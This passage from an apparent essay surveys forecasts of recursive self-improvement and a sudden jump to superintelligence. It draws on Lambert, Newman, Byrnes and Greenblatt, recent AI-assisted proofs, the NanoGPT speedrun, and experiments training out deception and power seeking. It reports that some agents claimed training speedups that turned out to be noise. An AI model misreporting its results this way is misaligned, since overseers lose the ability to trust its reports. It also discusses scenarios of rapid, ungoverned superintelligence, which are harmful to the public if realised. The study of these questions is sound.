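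Lambert also thinks the loop loses efficiency as a company adds agents. Similar models tend to produce similar ideas, and someone has to direct them. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done, but few researchers can use thirty or forty well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem.

He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If only a fraction *p* of a job can be shared, *n* workers finish it 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times as fast as one worker. When *p* is 0.9, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast and a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, but no number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast.

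The equation that Forethought and others use also gives diminishing returns to extra labour, through the exponent λ, but it has no ceiling. With λ at 0.3, a thousand times as much labour speeds up research about eightfold, and a million times as much speeds it up about 63-fold. The two sides therefore disagree only about whether the returns from extra agents eventually stop. The answer depends partly on whether *p* stays fixed. The ceiling rises if better models take over the work that people now do in sequence, and Lambert gives no strong reason why that could not happen.

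The last friction is money and internal politics. Agents can make small improvements for less than $1 million a day, but Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to give AI billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run its own experiments from start to finish. People would still decide which projects get the chips, so the self-improvement loop would not fully close. In March Lambert thought this would have only a very minor effect on the pace of improvement. By September, in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he called it a major factor in building strong models.

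Lambert goes further than Dearnaley. He expects progress in the long run to look more like a straight line than an exponential, which would rule out lasting acceleration as well as a sudden jump. He still expects "a year (or more)" of rapid progress, and thinks that AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers. But he thinks language models have already been through several bursts that felt exponential at the time, first from larger training runs and then from longer reasoning, and that 2026 is another.

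Lambert refines this position in his September essay. He now accepts that designing and running experiments could soon go ten times faster, but not that people will form hypotheses or build up intuition at anything like that rate. He sees AI mainly as a way to sustain progress while its costs rise exponentially. He would change his mind if he saw breakthroughs that depended on imagination. He also warns against mistaking the results of running thousands of agents for self-improvement, since some of the gain comes from spending more on computing power.

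Researchers who agree about the limits of present training methods can still disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Lambert largely agreed with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill that these methods solve problems people know how to state, but don't generalise well to harder, unfamiliar ones that are difficult to check. Their forecasts surprised him, however. Schulman expected AI to surpass the best experts at all computer-based work within three or four years, and O'Neill within five to ten. Even the shorter forecast is too slow for foom, but it implies substantial progress.

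Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, points out that Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while others use it for any feedback at all. Two METR researchers, who had worked with seven economists to model how AI might speed up AI research, list several things that could stop an acceleration, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI leans towards faster scenarios than Lambert, but said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026) that the data published by OpenAI and Anthropic were not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining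 acceleration.

### Feedback that runs down

Steve Newman argues more broadly in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that feedback loops are common and all eventually stop. Teachers train the next generation of teachers, yet teaching has not improved without limit. Engineers design better chips using software that runs on existing ones, but chip performance has not risen uncontrollably either. Growth of this kind usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential in its first half and then flattens.

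These comparisons show that feedback alone is not enough, but they don't show that AI will reach a limit soon. Newman also considers what would happen once AI matches the best human researchers. He loosely equates automating half of the tasks in AI research with doubling the staff, and automating 90 per cent with having ten times as many. After full automation, the number of chips would limit the size of the workforce, which he guesses might grow a hundredfold. But by one estimate staff account for only 18 per cent of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them would free little money for more chips. Human text would also be less useful by then, and further improvements would be harder to find.

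Newman thought that the net result might be several years of progress at twice the usual pace, or just the usual pace for a little longer. He gave the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography, a costly way of printing chips that has kept chips improving without speeding up the improvement. He did not expect an explosion when AI reached human level, partly because it would do so at different times for different research tasks. He left the question open for AI well above human level, and thought that capabilities might then accelerate rapidly within months or years. He therefore rejected only the claim that acceleration or a jump must follow once AI matches people.

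He also listed signs to watch for. The most important was whether capabilities were improving faster than research spending, since a loop that needs ever more money to keep going does not sustain itself. The others were whether AI had moved beyond routine coding, how much leading models still depended on human data, and whether AI was becoming cheaper to run.

Newman has since moved somewhat towards the opposing view. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes 2026 as the year when AI seems to be starting to accelerate its own development. The supply of AI computing power has been doubling every seven months, largely because chip makers could switch their factories to AI chips, and this source of growth may run out by about 2030. Newman suggests that self-improvement could make up for this, so the overall pace of progress might not change much. But he now also lists a true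 intelligence explosion among the events that could change this outlook.

### People in the loop

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta's research laboratory FAIR think that AI's dependence on people could be an advantage, whereas most of the sceptics above think it slows progress. In their 2025 paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they propose that developers build AI to do research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the results. They call this co-improvement, and expect it to reach superintelligence sooner and more safely than trying to remove people from the research.

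Weston and Foerster argue that major advances in AI have usually needed new data and new methods together. Reasoning models, for example, came from combining collections of checkable problems with reinforcement learning. People found these combinations only after many smaller results and dead ends. AI is not yet mature enough to do all of this alone, and people and AI are currently good at different things, so Weston and Foerster expect a partnership to find the next such advance sooner. They also note that models improve most at skills that developers deliberately train, such as coding. Developers could train models to collaborate on research by creating tests and training data for it.

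Weston and Foerster propose this without an experiment comparing the speed of the two approaches. Their reasoning also depends on people having something to add. Once AI surpassed people at every part of research, waiting for human colleagues would slow it down, and a company in a race would have a strong reason to stop waiting. For now, the industry seems to expect people and AI to share the work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI keeps speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of model research and development.

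Co-improvement is compatible with accelerating progress, which is partly why Weston and Foerster want it. They hope that people working at every step would have more chances to steer. But they expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their plan therefore postpones the point at which AI could improve itself without people, and does not rule out a jump after that.

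## The view that a jump would come from a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, shares the sceptics' doubts about language models but still expects foom. He thinks language models use the wrong kind of learning algorithm for superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually find the right one. In *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025), he predicts that a small group could then go from an obscure research project to superintelligence in two years at most, with very few chips. "Foom" usually implies that AI improves AI, but the jump he describes doesn't need that.

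### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes calls the missing ingredient a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence that it exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns vision, language and everything else. People who doubt this about the cortex can apply the argument to the whole brain. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and evolution changed it little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah.

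Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation with the abilities of a real cortex. Existing simulations fall far short of that, so Byrnes concludes that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

Byrnes expects AI built on these ideas to work out how to do new jobs on its own. He thinks a company that wanted a language model to run a restaurant would collect files from successful restaurateurs or build a simulated restaurant to train it in. A person who opens a restaurant does neither. His test for human-level AI is whether it could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

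### Little computing power and little work

Byrnes guesses that AI with human ability and speed would need about as much computing power as one consumer gaming GPU (the graphics chip in a home computer), both to train and to run. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s, common data-centre chips that each perform about 10^15 operations a second, could do that in a little over three weeks. Byrnes expects training from a random start to adult ability to take perhaps a couple of weeks.

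This is low even for an estimate based on the brain. Davidson and Houlden's figure for human learning, 10^24 operations, is fifty times as high. Byrnes's figure rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. But a small group might be able to afford the computation even if his figure is fifty times too low. One reader estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 in 2025, so 10^24 would have cost less than $1 million.

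Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes allows zero to two years of calendar time, counted from when the approach still seems irrelevant. At the low end, a single training run could produce the first impressive results and superintelligence in the same week. Two years is longer than foom normally allows, but the last part, from human level upwards, could still take only weeks.

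### A jump without self-improvement

To explain why this would be sudden, Byrnes uses a formula that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In the usual argument for an intelligence explosion, recalcitrance is high and rising, but automated researchers make optimization power grow even faster. If reaching superintelligence takes three million person-years of work, a company with 3,000 researchers would need a thousand years, so no sudden jump can happen until AI multiplies the workforce.

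Byrnes instead expects fast progress because little work would be needed. Fifteen people can do 30 person-years of work in two years without any help from AI. Self-improvement might shorten the last part of this period, but he thinks it would come too late to matter much. He differs here from Yudkowsky, who emphasised how good AI would be at AI research. Byrnes expects AI to become good at research through a general competence that makes it good at everything else too.

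Part of the final step would need hardly any research. Developers could run a human-level system faster, make it larger, or copy it and let the copies share what they learn. If one gaming chip can run one such system, the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions. Byrnes imagines the result as a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. They could spend a day reading about an unfamiliar subject and then understand it better than any expert.

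### The comparison with AlphaZero

This argument depends on the claim that little work separates the first impressive results from superintelligence. Byrnes supports the claim by comparing the new AI with AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. A language model acquires most of human knowledge easily, by imitating text, but is then hard to improve further. AlphaZero had to discover even elementary tactics for itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but it then needed very little more to become far better than any human, because its method didn't depend on what people could do.

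Byrnes thinks the brain is more like AlphaZero in this respect. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. He predicts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would never produce grammatical text.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, checked the comparison in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. This was less than a threefold increase in training, but Greenblatt warns that comparing two points in a single run can make progress look faster than it is. He estimates that it would take 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 standard deviations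 above it.

He expects AI in general to improve more slowly than this, by about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute around the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same climb would take almost 40,000 times the starting compute. If the start is Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 operations, the total would be about forty times the compute used to train GPT-4, which a large company could afford but a team in a basement could not.

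Go is also unusually easy to practise. The rules always determine who won, a program can play millions of games, and losing does no harm. An AI learning to run a company would have none of these advantages. Byrnes's best answer is that people built up mathematics over centuries with little feedback from the outside world.

### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, though he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved as of 2025 despite a long-standing $1 million prize. He argues that even billions of dollars might not have been enough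 to produce a proof. The proof still need not be complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version. It passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*.

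The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports part of Byrnes's argument. Mathematicians searched for generations for a proof that did exist, so decades of failure to find the brain's algorithm are only weak evidence that there is nothing to find. But the proof is enormous, so unless someone finds a shorter one, the problem is a poor example of a simple idea that people overlooked. The proof also came only seventeen months after Byrnes used the problem as an example. This makes forecasts based on how long human researchers have been stuck look less reliable, especially as Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

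### Whether early versions would attract attention

Greenblatt's main objection is that a bad version of a technology usually comes before a good one. Researchers would first get the new algorithm to work inefficiently, on a very large number of chips. They might also combine it with language models, so it would add to existing progress. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

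Byrnes replies that early versions would do nothing that language models don't already do better. They would attract little money or attention, and their developers would rather improve them than sell them. He also doubts that adding imitation would help. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means, and she would probably learn less if she automatically repeated it in similar situations. Greenblatt thinks this shows only that careless imitation is harmful. Developers already combine imitation with trial and error in reasoning models, so they would surely try the same with a new algorithm.

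Byrnes also compares language models with the Go programs before AlphaGo, which already played quite well when a new method overtook them. Greenblatt points out that this comparison suggests a different future from the essay's. Language models would first automate a large share of human work, and a project with vast computing power would then overtake them in a year or two.

Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. This is a much stricter version of foom than Byrnes's argument requires. Greenblatt gives about a 10 per cent chance to the broader possibility that a new approach or a sudden algorithmic advance brings at least two years' worth of progress at once, before AI can fully automate AI research. He thinks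 people in AI safety tend to underrate this broader possibility.

### How simple the algorithm is

Even a small genome has room for many ideas, and another reader of the essay suggested that the brain might depend on twenty separate innovations. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself, so an AI with only some of the twenty should already work to some extent. Researchers might then build an AI as capable as an unskilled worker, or a human-level one that was extremely expensive to run, and spend years finding the rest. Byrnes answers that an AI without the essential parts wouldn't do anything impressive. A third reader's comparison supports him. Engineers developed the steam engine in stages from cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

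Other readers doubt that the cortex has a secret. Some think it does roughly what today's neural networks do, and that researchers have missed this because they expected something more elegant. Greenblatt adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. He thinks thirty pages could explain the core of modern language models, yet those models took many years of research to develop.

Byrnes looked at that history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), drawing on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In that earlier paper, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested key innovations in small training runs, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Byrnes concludes that the Transformer, the network design that language models have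 used since about 2018, made a huge difference, and that later changes to the core learning algorithm have added perhaps another tenfold gain. He attributes much of the remaining improvement to better data and to the Transformer's growing advantage in larger training runs.

If Byrnes is right, researchers usually get close to the limit of a new approach fairly quickly, so the next one might not need thousands of person-years of refinement. He says he is no expert on training language models and doesn't treat their history as strong evidence. That history also gives some reason to doubt his view, because it took about five years to get from the first language models of this kind to GPT-4. Byrnes blames much of the delay on building data centres and training a large pool of experts. A new algorithm could avoid that delay only if it needed as little computing power as he thinks.

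### Language models as rivals or discoverers

Language models might also reach superintelligence before anyone finds a different algorithm. Byrnes says they won't, "not soon, not ever", but doesn't argue for this in the essay. He explained more of his reasoning in a February 2026 interview. People started without science or textbooks, and over thousands of years they invented everything they now know. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed off for just as long with no new training data, could do the same. The models can hold new ideas in the text they are working on, but he thinks open-ended progress requires their weights to keep changing. If they trained on their own conclusions, he expects they would also absorb their mistakes and eventually get worse.

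Byrnes acknowledged in the interview that coding agents were an important development, though he hadn't installed one. He said he had never had a firm view of how far language models would go, but supposed he would have been surprised by what they could now do. He has stopped predicting that they will "plateau", because they may keep improving at some things without ever matching the brain at others. For example, he guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, Claude Code wouldn't use it as well as he could.

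This makes his view harder to test, since almost any success could count as something language models are good at. The most serious challenge to his view is reinforcement learning, because it lets language models learn from their own attempts, as AlphaZero did. In the summer of 2026 Byrnes argued that their abilities still come mostly from imitation. In his made-up example, random text solves a problem once in 10^100 attempts, pretraining raises this to once in a thousand, and reinforcement learning raises it to nine times in ten. Pretraining improves the success rate by a factor of 10^97, and reinforcement learning by only 900. But that factor of 900 makes a useless model useful, and the calculation doesn't show how far developers can take reinforcement learning as they spend more on it.

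Language models might instead find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects them to be helpful research tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch, but not to make the discovery on their own. If they did make it, he isn't sure he would care, because he is concerned with what happens afterward.

If language models discovered the algorithm, they could set off a jump without becoming superintelligent themselves. The discovery might also come sooner than Byrnes's forecast of 5 to 25 years, which he based on the recent pace of research. The remaining work would go faster too. If it divided up neatly, a thousand agents, each as productive as a person, could do 30 person-years of research in eleven days, so progress would probably be limited mainly by how long training runs took. The discovery would probably happen at a company with enormous data centres, which could immediately run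 huge numbers of copies of the new AI.

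## Whether language models can find designs that human research has missed

A language model could discover the learning algorithm Byrnes has in mind, or any other design good enough to set off a jump, only if such a design exists, thousands of well-paid researchers have missed it, and a model that learned from those researchers' papers and code, with no superhuman text to imitate, can find it. A rapid series of smaller discoveries could have the same effect, but the same doubts apply.

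### Proposing and testing

It helps to split discovery into two steps, proposing an idea and testing it. Suppose that each proposal has a small chance *p* of being the better design, independently of all the others. After *N* tests, the chance of having found it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in a million, a researcher who tested one idea a day would wait about 2,700 years on average for a success. An AI company could do better, depending on what a test costs. If each test costs $100, $100 million buys a million tests, with a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If each costs $1 million, the same money buys a hundred tests, and the chance falls to 0.01 per cent.

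| Cost of one test | Tests for $100 million | Chance of success if *p* is 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of success if *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| $1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

Reducing the resources each test needs by a factor of a hundred helps as much as making proposals a hundred times better. A model could therefore be much less original than a good researcher and still find designs that researchers have missed, as long as it can test its ideas using few resources.

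The formula makes real searches look more efficient than they are. Language models tend to repeat themselves, and a million versions of one idea don't amount to a million separate tries. Cheap tests are also sometimes wrong. If a $100 test wrongly passed one bad design in a thousand, the million tests would let through about a thousand bad designs along with perhaps one good one. Checking them at $1 million each would cost another $1 billion.

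### Results in mathematics and algorithms

Mathematics comes closest to the top row of the table, because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation and almost no risk of error. When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers certified it in a day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. None of this required anyone to understand the argument. Three days after the release, Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) pointed out that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from end to end.

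On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a rival draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft is more than 900 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, and Williams reported four days later that mathematicians were still working through it. A search that had to wait for mathematicians to check each proposal this way could not get through many.

The new ideas in the Riemann proof can also be separated from the old ones. According to Maier, the argument descends from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite fields (number systems with only finitely many elements). The method builds a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each point of the curve. Because a polynomial can vanish only a limited number of times, this limits the number of points. Over the ordinary whole numbers, vanishing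 "many times over" has no obvious meaning, so the method seemed not to apply. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, an established technique for carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another.

The argument therefore connected existing human ideas in a new way. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Few people know all of that work well, but a language model has read nearly all of it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein is now trying to make the proof readable for people. The second draft of his guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

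An earlier result on the same problem shows that mathematicians can get stuck on one approach for decades. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on a certain line. Between 1989 and 2020, mathematicians raised the share of zeros proven to lie on it from 40 per cent to 41.7 per cent, always by refining one method. In August 2026 a paper by Claude (2026) raised the share to two-thirds using pair correlation, a different approach dating from 1973. A member of staff had posed the problem and guided the investigation, but the paper credits the argument to Claude. Anthropic described the result as a by-product of a failed attempt on the hypothesis itself, and as an example of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

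In computer science, people had missed something much smaller. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the lowest possible total weight. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites work from as early as 1926 on how to find one. By 2000, Bernard Chazelle had an algorithm whose running time was proportional to the size of the network, multiplied by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. Others had removed the factor, but only by letting the algorithm make random choices.

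On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that needs neither the extra factor nor the random choices. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the work. Experts had looked for such an algorithm for decades without finding one. But it has almost no practical advantage over earlier algorithms, whereas a design that set off a jump to superintelligence would have to be far better than what people already have.

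How much the AI did alone varies widely. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s observation that most of the results OpenAI released that month came from a single prompt, whereas the Riemann proof took repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Other researchers use the models as partners. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) attributes the ideas behind two of its theorems to discussions with GPT-6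 Astra.

Lists of successes don't give the value of *p*, because they leave out the failures. One benchmark of 68 hard mathematical problems counts both. In a run that cost about $20,000, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, for $218 and $247. Across all its attempts, it solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. That is about $44,000 per solution, which is cheap, but the model had tried most of the unsolved problems two to five times each.

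### Whether AI development comes next

Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of proven forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A week before the proof came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the same thing was about to happen to AI research.

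Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, grants the common objection that AI proves conjectures in mathematics but does not ask deep questions or invent new fields. This matters to mathematicians because they want to understand their subject, and settling conjectures is only a small part of that. AI companies, by contrast, want cheaper training and smarter models, and they will use a method that works even if nobody can explain why. Patel thinks AI's patience and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, which served it so well in mathematics, should be worth even more in AI development. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

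His main historical example is the Transformer. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented it in 2015, two years before they did. Many researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and saw that it could make training more parallel. If Douglas is right, hundreds of capable people worked close to the field's most valuable design for two years without noticing it. The design looks easier to find in hindsight than it was, because researchers in 2015 had many other promising ideas to combine.

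The low cost of the test supports Patel's view, however. The smaller Transformer in the 2017 paper trained in twelve hours on eight chips, which would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. At that price, a long search could have tried a very large number of designs. The next big improvement may not be as cheap to test. A proof that passes the checker is correct, but a training method that works in a small run may do nothing in a large one, and some methods help only at large scale.

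In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities that people have, and that this makes them less productive. His forecast assumes that AI research does not require those abilities, because it consists largely of well-defined problems. The best way to test this assumption is to see what happens when agents work on AI.

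### Agents that improve AI systems

One of the clearest early successes was AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It stores a collection of programs, uses a language model to propose changes to them, tests the results automatically, and keeps the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the standard approach since 1969 had needed 49. On more than fifty open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth.

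AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of the software for training Google's own Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. Engineers had presumably tuned that code carefully, so the speedup is impressive. But the code was only a small part of the training process, and the change did not alter the models' design.

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a better comparison with people. In this public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR sorted the records by how obvious their ideas were. Shallow and moderate changes, such as tuning a setting or moving to a newer software library, sped up training about 21-fold. If the gains multiply,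 deeper ideas added roughly another 1.5-fold.

The third record introduced one of the deeper ideas, a new optimiser called Muon (an optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights at each training step). Developers of much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, have since adopted it, which shows that established laboratories do miss useful ideas. But people developed Muon. By April 2026 the contest's official history credited only four records to AI agents, and some of the relevant ideas may well have been in the agents' training data.

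METR then tested how much progress agents could make on their own on a problem that people had already optimised heavily. It measured what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget below which an agent makes more progress than a human for the same money and above which it makes less. METR estimated that making training 1 per cent faster took about 16 hours of human work, costing $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates of the effort behind each record. It then started six models from the 78th record, gave each one 32 H100s, and let it spend up to $10,000 over five days.

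GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported improvements that turned out to be noise. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on how much people are assumed to spend to get a given speedup. If people need $10,000 for each 1 per cent speedup, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if they need only $1,000, it falls to $120.

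The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two models' changes good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. But one change impressed the maintainer, in which GPT-5.5 studied its own training logs, noticed where time was going, and rewrote the code that loads the data.

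This is fairly strong evidence against Patel's view, at least for those models. A training run in this contest takes eight chips less than two minutes, so even with repeats to rule out noise, a test needs about as little compute as any in AI research. One human contributor said that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". If such small tests were enough, the agents should have found more than 1 or 2 per cent. Their proposals were too similar, so *N* in the formula was much smaller than it looked. However, both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and weaker at the kind of problem-solving that produced the autumn's results in mathematics.

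Small gains can also add up. The contributions to the speedrun after the nineteenth record each cut the time by at most 8 per cent, but together they cut it by 57 per cent. About seventy successive gains of 1 per cent would double efficiency. Agents that kept finding such gains would eventually achieve as much as one brilliant idea, but these agents quickly ran out of them.

### Beating experienced researchers

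Agents have done better on problems that people have worked on less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each team of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared results. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method had closed. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities failed.

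For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, for their own ideas. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

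The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test an idea and revise it, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of that advantage is luck, since the best of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. But the winning methods also beat the untrained models on tests that the agents had never seen, and they still worked on larger models. The experiment illustrates the search model well, because the agents didn't need better ideas than people when they could try so many.

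They also stayed close to published work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed one published approach, and on power seeking, 95 per cent used the same family of training methods. When Chen and colleagues started runs from human ideas, the results were no better. In another experiment, the researchers accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In open-ended tests, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

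That judge scored the agents about as original as the people even before a simple filter raised the agents' scores. This is evidence against the idea that human training data limits models to human ideas. It doesn't show that the extra novelty is valuable, and one success and one failure are too few to tell.

A further experiment made a harder comparison, with a company's own methods. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than fifty attempts, the model trained on this data scored 65 per cent on a test of all ten behaviours. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 got close with only 2,400 training examples, but it found nothing better than Anthropic's existing methods.

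### Choosing which ideas to test

When a test costs $1 million, a company can afford very few, so it needs someone who can pick the best proposals in advance. Researchers call this ability taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured it by showing models pairs of AI safety proposals and asking which was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers had judged confidently, with scores at least two points apart.

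They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60 per cent of the time, which is less than two standard errors above chance with 92 pairs. Nearly all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from a coin flip.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Fourteen models averaged about 51 per cent when choosing how to continue a research project. Models' ability to come up with ideas may be developing faster than their ability to judge them. *rTaste* (2026) asked agents to read a new paper and propose five inexpensive follow-up experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced most of the proposals that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, but the agents were less good at judging their own proposals.

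Human taste is far from perfect too. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed only 53 per cent of the time. One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A more serious problem with using human agreement as the standard is that a model would lose marks for recognising an idea the whole field has overlooked, since experts are likely not to find such an idea attractive.

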